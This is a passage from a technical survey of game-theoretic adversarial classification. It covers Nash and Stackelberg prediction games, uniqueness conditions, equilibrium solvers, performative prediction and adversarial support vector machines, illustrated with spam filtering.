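Under these assumptions, zᵀMz is positive for the second matrix and never negative for the other two. Unlike eigenvalues, these values add when the matrices are added, so the whole pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite and the equilibrium is unique. The game with three equilibria fails the condition on the penalties because its ρ_Lρ_A is 0.01, while the square of ½(ℓ_L′ + ℓ_A′) is about 0.19 at the middle equilibrium. The slopes there have opposite signs, as the 2009 theorem required, but their sum is far from zero.

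The strong assumption is that the two players' losses have equal second derivatives. Brückner and colleagues call this a crucial restriction and warn that the equilibrium may not be unique if the costs differ arbitrarily. The players can meet it by using the same loss function with the sign of the score reversed for one of them, provided the loss depends only on the label times the score and has the same second derivative at opposite scores. The logistic loss meets these conditions. An exponential loss does not, because it curves far more on one side of zero than on the other. The assumption also rules out pairing a learner that has a logistic loss with an attacker whose loss grows in proportion to the score. Strong enough penalties could restore uniqueness even in that case, because the choice sets and any negative contribution from M₁ are bounded, but the theorem does not cover it.

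When ρ_A is small, the attacker can change messages a great deal, so old mail predicts future mail poorly. To meet the condition on ρ_Lρ_A, the learner then has to regularise more strongly, which is good practice anyway when training data are unreliable.

### Nash logistic regression and the bound for equal weights

The learner's loss could be 1 for each wrong decision and 0 for each right one, while the attacker's loss could be 1 for each blocked message. These losses jump at a score of zero, so they are neither convex nor smooth. Brückner and colleagues replace them with two pairs of smoother losses, each of which gives a learning method.

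Nash logistic regression uses the logistic loss. With z for the score w·x̂, the losses are

Learner: log(1 + e^(−yz))

Attacker: log(1 + e^z).

The attacker's loss ignores the label, because honest senders count as part of the attacker here and they also lose when the filter blocks their mail. Both losses have the second derivative e^z/(1 + e^z)², so the strong assumption holds. The regulariser ½‖w‖² gives λ_L = 1, and averaging half the squared distance over n messages gives λ_A = 1/n. Since τ is below 1, a sufficient condition for a unique equilibrium is

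ρ_L ρ_A ≥ n Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ.

If every cost factor is 1/n, the right-hand side equals 1, and the condition becomes

ρ_L ≥ 1/ρ_A.

With ρ_A = 8, for instance, any ρ_L of at least 0.125 guarantees uniqueness. Unequal factors can make the condition stricter or looser. The right-hand side approaches n if both players put nearly all their weight on the same message, and zero if they care about entirely different messages.

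The bound is so high because of legitimate mail. For spam, the two slopes have opposite signs, and half their sum always lies between −½ and ½. For legitimate mail, both players want a negative score, so the slopes have the same sign. Half their sum is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which approaches 1 for the high-scoring legitimate messages that the filter blocks.

Players with shared aims can still face several equilibria because they have to coordinate. With a single legitimate message that has one feature and x = 0, the learner and the sender both want w·x̂ to be negative, which they can achieve with a positive w and a negative x̂ or the reverse. At ρ_L = ρ_A = 0.2, the equilibria are w = 1.18 with x̂ = −1.18, w = −1.18 with x̂ = 1.18, and w = x̂ = 0. Solving the two derivative equations for general ρ_L and ρ_A shows that this game has three equilibria when ρ_Lρ_A is below ¼, and one otherwise.

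So for equal cost factors, no general guarantee of this form could start below ¼, while the proven one starts at 1. Particular games can have a unique equilibrium with much weaker penalties. The game with one spam message has one for every x unless ρ_Lρ_A falls below about 0.02. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends Rosen's condition to give another sufficient condition for uniqueness in some concave games.

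### The Nash support vector machine

In Nash logistic regression, every training message usually affects the filter. When the equilibrium lies inside the choice sets and not on their edges, w is a weighted sum of the altered messages. None of the weights in that sum is zero, because the slope of the logistic loss never quite reaches zero. A support vector machine ignores messages that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, but its hinge loss has a kink. Brückner and colleagues therefore designed the trigonometric loss, which has a smooth bend of adjustable width. For a smoothness factor s > 0 it is

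- −yz, if yz < −s
- ½(s − yz) − (s/π) cos(πyz/(2s)), if yz lies between −s and s
- 0, if yz > s.

The loss is zero for a clearly correct message, and for a clearly misclassified one it equals how far the score falls on the wrong side of zero. A piece of cosine curve joins these two straight lines. The second derivative is (π/(4s)) cos(πz/(2s)) on the curved section and zero elsewhere. It does not depend on the label y, so the curvatures of the two players' losses match here too. The learner uses this loss with the true label, and the attacker uses it with the label −1 for every message. The resulting method is the Nash support vector machine, which has the same uniqueness condition as Nash logistic regression, except that ρ_Lρ_A must strictly exceed n Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ.

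Both methods involve a very large number of variables, because the attacker may change every term in every training message. One of the email collections that Brückner and colleagues used contains 541,713 different terms. To reduce the number of variables, they assume that w and all altered messages are combinations of the original training messages, so each message needs only n coordinates. With 400 training emails, the learner chooses 400 numbers and the attacker chooses 160,000. The assumption also lets them use kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two messages without listing their features.

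A drawback is that the attacker's solution is then a list of coordinates, and the attacker still has to find an email that matches it. This search is hard and usually has more than one solution. The choice among exact matches does not affect the game, since each player's outcome is the same for all of them.

### Finding the equilibrium by line search

The learner still has to find the unique equilibrium. If the players reply to each other in turn, their replies can diverge, as they did in the one-input game at γ = 1. Brückner and colleagues offer two solvers that avoid this. The first comes from von Heusinger and Kanzow's *Relaxation Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Inexact Line Search* (2008), and Brückner and Scheffer had already used a version of it in 2009.

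This solver turns the search for an equilibrium into a minimisation. For a current pair (w, x̂) and a proposed pair (w′, x̂′), the Nikaido–Isoda function adds up what each player would save by switching alone. With equal cost factors, it is

N = [J_L(w, x̂) − J_L(w′, x̂)] + [J_A(w, x̂) − J_A(w, x̂′)].

With unequal factors, the attacker's saving on each message counts cᵢ/dᵢ times. Let V(w, x̂) be the largest value of N over all proposals, which is the total that the players could save by switching to their best responses. V is never negative, because each player can always stay put and save nothing. It is zero exactly when neither player can save anything, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The solver therefore tries to bring V down to zero, in these steps:

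1. Start with any allowed w and with the unaltered messages, x̂ = x.
2. Compute each player's best response to the other's current choice.
3. Draw a straight line from the current pair to the pair of best responses.
4. Try going the whole way along this line, then a fifth of the way, then a twenty-fifth, and so on, until V falls by a sufficient amount.
5. Move to that point and repeat from step 2, until the choices barely change.

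The required decrease in V is proportional to the step length and to the squared distance between the current pair and the best responses. This rule excludes steps that barely reduce V. If 30 reductions in step length do not produce an acceptable step, the solver stops without a solution.

A full step in step 4 would move both players to their best responses, which can overshoot. If the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite, a short enough step in the same direction always lowers V, so the uniqueness conditions also guarantee that the solver makes progress. This holds even if V is not convex. Von Heusinger and Kanzow give an example of a two-player game that meets their conditions for convergence, although V is not convex near the only equilibrium.

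Earlier versions of the method either shrank the steps on a fixed schedule, which was very slow, or searched for the exact minimum of V along the line, which took too much computation. Even the inexact search has to solve an optimisation problem for each player every time it evaluates V.

### Finding the equilibrium by extragradient descent

The second solver needs only slopes. In the notation used for Rosen's condition, u* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

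g(u*)·(u − u*) ≥ 0 for every allowed u.

This is a variational inequality, and it means that neither player can lower their own loss, to first order, by any allowed change. The obvious way to find such a point, having both players repeatedly move to lower their own losses at the same time, can fail when they move in discrete steps. Rosen had described a continuous version with differential equations.

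Suppose the learner chooses w to minimise wx̂ and the attacker chooses x̂ to minimise −wx̂. This game has an equilibrium at w = x̂ = 0. At w = 1 and x̂ = 0, the slope of the learner's cost in w is 0 and the slope of the attacker's cost in x̂ is −1. If each player moves downhill by the size of its slope, they reach w = 1 and x̂ = 1, which is farther from the equilibrium. Further steps spiral outwards.

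The extragradient method uses that first step only to look ahead:

1. From the current point u, take a downhill step for both players. If it leaves the allowed sets, go to the nearest allowed point instead.
2. Move part of the way towards the result, to a trial point ū. Shorten this move until the slopes at ū still point clearly downhill in the direction of travel.
3. Go back to u and take the real step, using the slopes at ū. Return to the allowed sets if necessary.
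4. Repeat until the choices barely change.

In the example, the trial point is w = x̂ = 1, where the slopes are 1 and −1. The method goes back to w = 1 and x̂ = 0 and moves against these slopes with half the step size, reaching w = x̂ = 0.5. The distance to the equilibrium falls from 1 to about 0.71, whereas the plain step would have raised it to about 1.41.

The real step goes straight to the plane through ū at right angles to g(ū) and stops there. Under the uniqueness conditions, the equilibrium lies on this plane or beyond it, and the current point lies on the near side, so the step always brings the players closer to the equilibrium. Projecting back onto the allowed sets cannot undo this gain, because the sets are convex and contain the equilibrium.

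In tests on email, the line search usually needed only a few rounds, but each round took a long time. The total time was up to 150 times that of the corresponding method without a game. Each round of the extragradient solver was quick, but it often needed several thousand of them. Brückner and colleagues could not say which solver was faster overall.

### Restarting the solvers

Brückner and colleagues also tested whether the equilibrium is unique in practice, and what happens when the penalties are too weak for the theorem to apply. They drew 400 emails at random from an email provider's collection and ran the extragradient solver from a random starting point until it converged. Then they ran the line search on the same emails from a different starting point and, after each of up to 40 rounds, measured the distance between its weight vector and the extragradient solution. They did this ten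 times for each pair of penalty weights, with ρ_A set to 1, 4, 16 or 64 and ρ_L ranging from twice the theorem's minimum of 1/ρ_A down to a small fraction of it.

Whenever ρ_L was at least 1/ρ_A, the two solvers reached the same equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. The weight vectors found by ordinary logistic regression and an ordinary support vector machine always differed from this equilibrium, by a distance of between 0.01 and 2. The solvers also agreed in every repetition when ρ_L was too small by a factor of 2 or 4. With still weaker regularisation, some runs failed to converge or approached different equilibria. The paper's text reports this for values of ρ_L that were too small by factors of 8 and 16, but the legend of the graph gives 16 and 64. The 2011 preprint and Brückner's thesis contain the same discrepancy.

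Agreement between restarts is evidence of a unique equilibrium but not proof, since, as Brückner and colleagues note, a second equilibrium may exist that the solvers are unlikely to find. Still, the factor of 4 matches the game with one legitimate message, where several equilibria appear only when ρ_Lρ_A is below ¼. The theorem's bound of 1 comes from legitimate messages with very high scores. If the filter lets all legitimate mail through, half the sum of the slopes stays below ½ for every message, and the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite at that point whenever ρ_Lρ_A is at least ¼. This may be why the restarts agreed somewhat beyond the range the theorem covers.

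## Letting the learner move first, from 2011

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer let the learner move first because spammers can probe a filter, and a Nash strategy is safe only against an attacker who has not seen the filter and who plays its part in a unique equilibrium. When the learner moves first, the attacker doesn't have to know the learner's costs or work out an equilibrium. It sees w and only needs to minimise its own cost. The learner doesn't need a unique equilibrium either, because it plans for whichever of the attacker's best replies is worst for the learner. But Brückner still assumes, among other things, that the learner fully knows the attacker's cost function and that the attacker really does minimise it.

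### One optimisation problem inside another

With the costs J_L and J_A, the learner's problem is

minimise over w: the largest J_L(w, x̂) over all x̂ in R(w),

where R(w) is the set of altered samples that minimise J_A(w, x̂). It looks like the minimax problem, except that the attacker here chooses only from its own best replies and not from every change it could make.

When the learner moves first, its problem is a bilevel program. Jeroslow proved in 1985 that bilevel programs are NP-hard even if every objective and constraint is linear, although a linear program with a single player can be solved in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for linear bilevel programs would yield one for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems for which no such method is known.

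*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) proved that the linear problem stays just as hard when the leader controls only a single number between 0 and 1. In the proof, the follower turns the base-3 digits of that number into n yes-or-no values, so the leader is in effect searching through 2ⁿ combinations. The problem becomes tractable if the number of follower variables is fixed, but in spam filtering the follower is the attacker, who may change every word count in every message.

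Brückner and Scheffer trace the difficulty to the limits on what the attacker may choose. Suppose there is one message with one feature, the attacker's loss is the score w·x̂, and x̂ may not fall below zero. The attacker's best reply is then x − w/ρ_A when that is positive, and zero otherwise. As a function of w, this reply has a kink at w = ρ_A x. One kink is harmless, but with thousands of words in hundreds of messages the learner's objective has many kinks, and gradient-based methods can fail at them.

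### Reducing the reply to one number per message

They therefore dropped the limits and let the attacker move a message to any point of the feature space. Only two terms of the attacker's cost then contain the altered message x̂ᵢ:

dᵢ ℓ_A(w·x̂ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_A/2n)‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The loss depends on x̂ᵢ only through the score. Moving at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged and still costs something, so the attacker moves along w and nowhere else. Setting the derivative to zero confirms this:

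dᵢ ℓ_A′(w·x̂ᵢ, yᵢ) w + (ρ_A/n)(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ) = 0.

Hence

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(n dᵢ/ρ_A) ℓ_A′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ).

The last equation has only one solution, even though the unknown τᵢ appears on both sides. As τᵢ grows, the left side increases, while the right side never increases because the slope of a convex loss never decreases. Since the adversary has a single best reply in feature space, the learner no longer has to plan for the worst of several. Different emails may share the same feature vector, but the filter treats them alike.

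The two nested problems become one:

minimise over w and τ: Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ_L(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (ρ_L/2)‖w‖²

subject to τᵢ + (n dᵢ/ρ_A) ℓ_A′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) = 0 for every i.

For 400 training emails and a vocabulary of 541,713 terms, the attacker's part shrinks from about 217 million unknown numbers to 400.

If the losses are smooth, so is this program, and sequential quadratic programming can be applied to it. At each step, the solver makes a linear approximation of the constraints and a quadratic approximation of the objective, adjusted for the constraints' curvature. It solves this simpler problem, uses the solution to update its current point, and repeats. The method needs the first two derivatives of the learner's loss and the first three of the attacker's, because the constraint already contains the first derivative of the attacker's loss. It searches for a point that meets the first-order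 conditions, where no small change allowed by the constraints lowers the objective to first order.

Such a point need not be the best one, because the term τᵢ‖w‖² makes the program non-convex. Take a single legitimate message with one feature, x = 0.5, a learner with the logistic loss, an attacker whose loss is the score, ρ_A = 1 and ρ_L = 0.2. The sender replies with x̂ = 0.5 − w, so the learner's cost is

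log(1 + e^(w(0.5 − w))) + 0.1w².

Three weights meet the first-order conditions. The learner's objective has its global minimum of 0.26 at w = −1.32, a local minimum of 0.41 at w = 1.69, and a local maximum of 0.73 between them at w = 0.31. A search that starts at w = 1 and only moves downhill ends at the worse minimum. The learner still predicts the sender's reply correctly there, because the constraint forces τ to fit whatever w the solver reaches, but it misses the better filter. The least-squares version of the game avoids this problem, and Wei and colleagues solve it to global optimality.

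### Three kinds of attacker

The attacker's loss function determines the type of classifier that results. Brückner and Scheffer considered three loss functions, and for two of them the classifier is an existing type of support vector machine.

An attacker with the worst-case loss gains exactly what the learner loses, so ℓ_A = −ℓ_L and dᵢ = cᵢ. The reduction above fails here because ℓ_L and −ℓ_L cannot both be convex unless they are straight lines. But the attacker's problem splits into one maximisation per message, and Brückner and Scheffer replace the modification cost with a limit on how far each message may move. With the hinge loss, the result is the support vector machine for invariances that Teo, Globerson and colleagues had proposed in 2007, where each message may move anywhere within a ball around it. For a ball of radius r, the worst loss is [1 − y w·x + r‖w‖]₊, which is convex in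 w.

Replacing the attacker's penalty on distance with a fixed limit is exact only for one w at a time. Under the penalty, an attacker on the sloping part of the hinge loss moves a message by (n cᵢ/ρ_A)‖w‖. This shifts the score in proportion to ‖w‖², whereas an attack with a fixed radius shifts it in proportion to ‖w‖. The penalty therefore gives the learner more reason to keep the weights small.

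The linear loss, ℓ_A = z for a score z, describes a sender who always gains from a lower score. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so τᵢ = −n dᵢ/ρ_A, and the attack lowers the score of message i by

κᵢ = (n dᵢ/ρ_A)‖w‖².

If the learner uses the hinge loss, spam must score at least 1 + κᵢ before the attack to incur no loss, and legitimate mail must score at most −(1 − κᵢ). These are the constraints of the support vector machine with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor introduced in 2003 for sorting Chinese documents. For example, if the cost factors are equal, ‖w‖² = 4 and ρ_A = 8, then κ is 0.5, so spam must score at least 1.5 and legitimate mail at most −0.5. As ρ_A grows, κ goes to zero and the constraints become those of the ordinary support vector machine.

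Spam changes more than legitimate mail, so it makes sense to give spam the wider margin. The linear model does this, but in an odd way, because it has honest senders rewrite their mail as much as spammers do, even when the filter would have delivered it anyway.

The logistic loss, ℓ_A = log(1 + e^z), corrects this. Its slope is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones, so a sender whose mail already gets through has little reason to change it. With the same weights and ρ_A = 8, the attack lowers a score of 3 by 0.46 but a score of −3 by only 0.02, whereas the linear attacker would lower both by 0.5. When Brückner and Scheffer computed the replies on real email with ρ_A = 4, the model predicted about 32 word changes per spam message and 3 per legitimate one. This version also meets all the conditions of the reduction and of the solver. However, τᵢ no longer has a simple formula,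 so the solver has to find it along with w.

### Feature vectors without emails

The reduction assumes that every point in the feature space corresponds to some real email. Brückner and Scheffer represent an email as a list of ones and zeros that records which words it contains. The reply x + τw turns these into fractions and negative numbers. If τ = −0.5 and the word "free" has a weight of 0.8, the value for "free" becomes 0.6 in a message that contains the word and −0.4 in one that doesn't. The model's predicted number of word changes is a sum of such fractional changes, so ten words that each rise by 0.1 count as one added word.

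In their experiments, Brückner and Scheffer trained the filters in different coordinates, which they derived from the similarities between training emails by kernel principal component analysis. Each email becomes a list of real numbers, so fractional values are normal. But there are only finitely many lists of ones and zeros to map into this continuous space, so some points in it still correspond to no email. More generally, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, point out that most feature maps are neither one-to-one nor onto, so a feature vector may match several real objects or none.

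For example, with the linear loss and equal cost factors, deleting a word of weight wⱼ lowers the attacker's loss by wⱼ but adds a penalty of ρ_A/2, so a real spammer deletes it only if wⱼ exceeds ρ_A/2. The model's spammer reduces it by wⱼ/ρ_A. The real reply is therefore the model's reply rounded to the nearest whole word. At ρ_A = 1, the model leaves 0.4 of a word with weight 0.6, while the real spammer removes it completely. If a message contains a hundred words with a weight of 0.1 each, the model removes a tenth of each and lowers the score by 1, while the real spammer changes nothing. So the model understates attacks on a few high-weight words and overstates attacks on many low-weight ones.

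Requiring word counts to be whole numbers makes the computation harder still. Jeroslow showed that bilevel linear programs with yes-or-no variables are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) extends this result to whole-number variables in general, which would include word counts.

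In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) model an attacker who chooses how often each word appears in the spam it generates, rather than editing messages. They replace the jump between 0 and 1 with a steep, smooth curve, so the features stay close to whole words and the solver can still use derivatives. The attacker's problem is then no longer convex and may have several best replies, so the reduction to τ does not apply. Benfield and colleagues report more accurate predictions on later spam and fake reviews than Brückner and Scheffer's model gave. But they also dropped the modification cost and used a different solver, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the more realistic features.

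### Update speed decides who leads

The 2011 model makes the learner the leader because the filter exists before the attack, although the next version of the filter comes after that attack. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue that the order of play depends on how fast each side updates.

If a spam filter stays in place for many months, spammers have time to find the messages that pass it most easily, so they should choose the best reply to that filter. If the provider instead retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a spammer's earnings for the week depend on the retrained filter and hardly at all on the one that was running when the week began. The spammer should then anticipate the retraining when choosing messages, as a Stackelberg leader does.

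So the slower side leads. The attacker can lead without announcing its plans because the learner has finished adapting before the attacker moves again. This answers Brückner and Scheffer's objection to models with the attacker as leader, which was that no attacker would disclose its plans.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that a learner can lead or follow in the Stackelberg game by choosing how fast it updates, provided that its speed differs enough from the attackers' and that the attackers learn from experience. The learner only has to retrain until its model settles if it wants to follow. To lead, it deploys a slightly perturbed model, waits for the attackers to adapt, and uses the resulting loss to choose its next step. It never needs to know the attackers' cost function, which removes the most demanding assumption of the 2011 game.

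But experimenting in this way is slow. A provider that has to wait a month for spammers to adapt to each deployment can make only twelve a year. Even if the learner's loss after the attack is convex in w, the bound on the average excess loss shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of deployments, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many deployments.

### Stable and optimal models

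There is also the possibility that neither side looks ahead. The learner trains a filter, the attacker replies, the learner retrains on the new data, and so on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this process for any model whose release changes the data. Let D(w) be the distribution of data after the learner releases w. A model is stable if it has the smallest loss on the data it brings about:

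w_S minimises the expected loss of w on D(w_S).

A model is optimal if no other model does better on the data that the other model would bring about:

w_O minimises the expected loss of w on D(w).

A stable model is a fixed point because retraining it returns the same model. In a prediction game, D(w) contains the attacker's best reply to w. An optimal model is therefore the leader's solution of the Stackelberg game, as Perdomo and colleagues note. A stable model and the attack on it are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

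One of their examples shows the difference between stable and optimal models without an attacker. A feature X is 1 or −1, the model predicts an outcome with probability ½ + wX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εwX, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. The stable weight is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal weight is μ/(1 − 2ε). At μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, these are 0.27 and 0.4. The stable model predicts the true probabilities exactly, but the optimal model has a lower expected squared error (0.170 instead of 0.179) because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes less random.

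Retraining can also fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < m/β.

ε is the most that the data can move when w moves by one unit, m is the smallest curvature of the learner's loss in w, and β is the most that the slope of this loss can change when the data move by one unit. If the loss is not strongly convex (m = 0), retraining can make w jump back and forth forever, no matter how little the data move in response.

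Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who reply to a model by moving from x to x − εw. Brückner and Scheffer's attacker replies in the same way when its loss is linear, with ε = 1/ρ_A. The 2012 uniqueness theorem for Nash prediction games does not cover this attacker when the learner uses the logistic loss, but the condition on retraining does. With one feature, equal cost factors and the regulariser (ρ_L/2)w², m is at least ρ_L and β is about 1.1. There is therefore exactly one stable model, and hence one Nash equilibrium, whenever ρ_Lρ_A exceeds about 1.1.

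A stable model may still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and not too sensitive to the data, and the data are not too sensitive to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic argue in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that this bound is often too loose to be useful, and construct a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. When the model is w, all the data lie at the point εw, and the loss on data z is −βw·z + (m/2)‖w‖². The only stable model is w = 0. Once the data respond to w, the loss is (m/2 − εβ)‖w‖². If ε lies between m/(2β) and m/β, retraining converges to w = 0, but every other model has a lower loss.

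In that example the data move in the direction that lowers the learner's loss, and a learner who ignores this misses the benefit. An attacker would move the data the other way, and w = 0 would then also be optimal. Yet stable models can also do badly against an attacker. In the one-input game with a limit on w, the poor equilibrium w = 10 is stable, but its loss is more than three times that of the optimal w = 1.

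Optimal models are harder to find than stable ones. Retraining a model once shows whether it is stable, but checking that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it induces, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains. Miller and colleagues prove that the search for an optimal model is a convex problem if ε is at most m/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and if the data's reaction to the model meets a further condition. The attacker with linear loss meets that condition when the learner's loss is convex. So for the one-feature logistic learner, the Stackelberg program has no local minima worse than the global one once ρ_Lρ_A reaches about 2.2. In the example with two local minima, ρ_Lρ_A was 0.2.

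### When the learner does better by following

A learner that moves first gets the best result that any commitment can achieve, but it might do better by moving second. In a zero-sum game, a player never does worse by moving second than by moving first, and does strictly better if the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. In other games, either player may do better by moving first or by moving second.

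In the one-input game, an attacker who moves first sets the input to zero when the modification cost γ is below 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The attacker never makes a smaller change, because the learner would undo it.

| γ | Learner leads | Attacker leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | learner 0.56, attacker 0.13 | learner 1, attacker 0.25 |
| 1.5 | learner 0.15, attacker 0.75 | learner 0, attacker 1 |
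| 3 | learner 0.02, attacker 1.5 | learner 0, attacker 1 |

When the attacker faces only a small penalty for changing the data, both players prefer the learner to move first. At γ = 1.5, each player prefers to move second. At γ = 3, both prefer the attacker to move first, because the attacker then has no reason to disguise the data.

Zrnic and colleagues found the same shared preference in two standard learning problems. In their linear regression example, people shift their features by a distance of up to B to raise the predicted outcome. If the true weights have length 1 and there is no noise, a learner who leads loses B²/(2(1 + B²)), which is 0.4 at B = 2. If the people lead, they shift by only 1, because the learner would respond to a larger shift by shrinking the weights so much that the people would gain less. The learner then loses 0.25, and the people raise their predictions by 0.5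 instead of 0.4. For B up to 1, it makes no difference who leads.

This example depends on the model having no intercept, a constant that the learner could add to every prediction. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so a learner with an intercept could subtract the shift under either order of play and would no longer gain from following. The logistic regression example is closer to spam filtering, because only people with a negative label change their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that there, too, neither side does worse when the people lead. In simulations with B = 2, both sides did better with the people leading when 10% or 50% of the labels were positive. When 90% were positive, or when B = 1, the order made no difference in the long run.

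These gains depend on the attackers holding back. Zrnic and colleagues treat all attackers as one player, who limits manipulation because too much would provoke a harsher model. One spammer among thousands has no such incentive, since the filter will hardly react to that spammer's messages alone, and the others may reason the same way. Following is therefore most promising for the learner when it faces a single large attacker or a coordinated group.

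The learner must also be able to see the altered data in time to use it. Brückner gives the example of an email provider, which may block some messages on arrival, for instance by the address of the sending server, but needs to classify the rest only when users fetch their mail. The provider can therefore use messages that arrive overnight to build the filter that will classify them in the morning. These messages arrive without labels, however, so the provider still has to learn from older mail what counts as spam.

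## Support vector machines against free-range and restrained attacks, 2012

The Stackelberg program of 2011 requires a cost function for the attacker and can have several local minima. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) avoids both difficulties by returning to the worst case. It specifies only how far the attacker can move a malicious point, and trains the learner against the most damaging move within that limit.

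An ordinary support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. It computes the score w·x + b, where the constant b shifts the boundary, and minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)]₊.

The second term is the hinge loss, weighted by C as in the deletion model. The hyperplanes where the score is −1 and 1 are 2/‖w‖ apart, so smaller weights widen the gap.

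### Two limits on the attacker

In both attack models, the attacker adds a displacement δ to a malicious point x to produce x̂ = x + δ, but cannot alter legitimate points.

The free-range attacker needs to know only the range of each feature, from minⱼ to maxⱼ. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting these at the 1st and 99th percentiles, to leave out a few extreme values. The limit on feature j is

C_f(minⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ δⱼ ≤ C_f(maxⱼ − xⱼ).

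C_f lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the attacker can move a point, as a fraction of the point's distance to either end of the range. At 0 there is no attack, and at 1 the attacker can move the point anywhere in the range.

The restrained attacker moves each malicious point only part of the way towards a harmless-looking target xᵗ, since disguise reduces the point's value to the attacker. The target can be the average legitimate point, a single legitimate point, or an artificial one. The limit is

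0 ≤ (xⱼᵗ − xⱼ)δⱼ ≤ C_ξ (1 − C_δ |xⱼᵗ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |xⱼᵗ|)) (xⱼᵗ − xⱼ)².

The left-hand inequality lets the feature move only towards the target. Dividing the right-hand inequality by the gap xⱼᵗ − xⱼ shows that the feature can cover at most a fraction C_ξ(1 − C_δ r) of the gap, where r is the size of the gap relative to the two values. Both constants lie between 0 and 1. C_δ represents how much value a point loses by moving, so a larger C_δ means a milder attack. C_ξ scales down the movement and is meant for classes that lie close together, where even C_δ = 1 would allow too much. In practice, it is enough to adjust one constant and fix the other at 1.

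A spam message that contains "free" four times and "meeting" once has x = (4, 1), where both counts can range from 0 to 5. The filter, with w = (0.5, −0.25) and b = 0, gives it a score of 1.75 and no loss.

With C_f = 0.5, the free-range attacker can change "free" by anything from −2 to 0.5, and "meeting" by anything from −0.5 to 2. The most damaging choice is δ = (−2, 2). The message becomes (2, 3), its score falls to 0.25, and the loss is 0.75.

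The restrained attacker now aims at the average legitimate message, (1, 3), with C_ξ = C_δ = 1. For "free", r is 3/5, so the attacker can cover 40% of the gap of 3. For "meeting", r is 2/4, so it can cover half of the gap of 2. The message becomes (2.8, 2), with a score of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1. Lowering C_δ to 0.5 raises the two shares to 70% and 75%, and the loss to 0.675.

The direction of the change also matters. If the filter gave "meeting" a weight of +0.25, the free-range attacker would reduce the word's count, while the restrained attacker, which could only raise the count, would leave it unchanged.

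The farther a feature is from its target, the smaller the share of that distance it can move, but the movement itself can still be larger, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues write. With a target of 1 and C_δ = 1, a count of 2 can fall by 0.67 and a count of 3 by 1. The formula also depends on where zero lies. If a message lacks a word, or if the point and its target have opposite signs, r is 1, and at C_δ = 1 the attacker cannot move that feature. This setting therefore excludes the spammer who adds new words, as the scaling model of 2007 did.

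### From the worst case to one convex problem

For a malicious point, the worst-case hinge loss is

max over δ of [1 − (w·(x + δ) + b)]₊ = [1 − (w·x + b) + s]₊,

where s is the largest drop in the score that the limits allow. Legitimate points keep their ordinary loss, so s is zero for them. The remaining task is to find s, which means minimising w·δ. This expression multiplies the two players' choices, but for a fixed w it is a linear program, and so it has a dual with the same value. For the free-range attack the dual is

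s = min over u and v of C_f Σⱼ [uⱼ(xⱼ − minⱼ) + vⱼ(maxⱼ − xⱼ)],

with uⱼ − vⱼ = wⱼ and neither uⱼ nor vⱼ negative.

In the example, u = (0.5, 0) and v = (0, 0.25), so s = 0.5 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 4) = 1.5, which is the drop from 1.75 to 0.25. Adding the same amount to uⱼ and vⱼ would still satisfy the constraint but make the sum larger. At the minimum, a positive weight therefore appears only in u and a negative one only in v. This means the attacker lowers every feature that counts towards spam and raises every feature that counts against it.

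As in the deletion model, the learner can then choose u and v together with w:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to, for every i,

- ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + sᵢ
- sᵢ ≥ C_f Σⱼ [uᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − minⱼ) + vᵢⱼ(maxⱼ − xᵢⱼ)]
- uᵢⱼ − vᵢⱼ = wⱼ if point i is malicious, and 0 if it is legitimate
- uᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Every constraint is linear and the objective is convex and quadratic, so standard software finds the global minimum. Any permitted u and v give an upper bound on the damage, and the minimisation lowers that bound to the true damage wherever the bound affects the loss.

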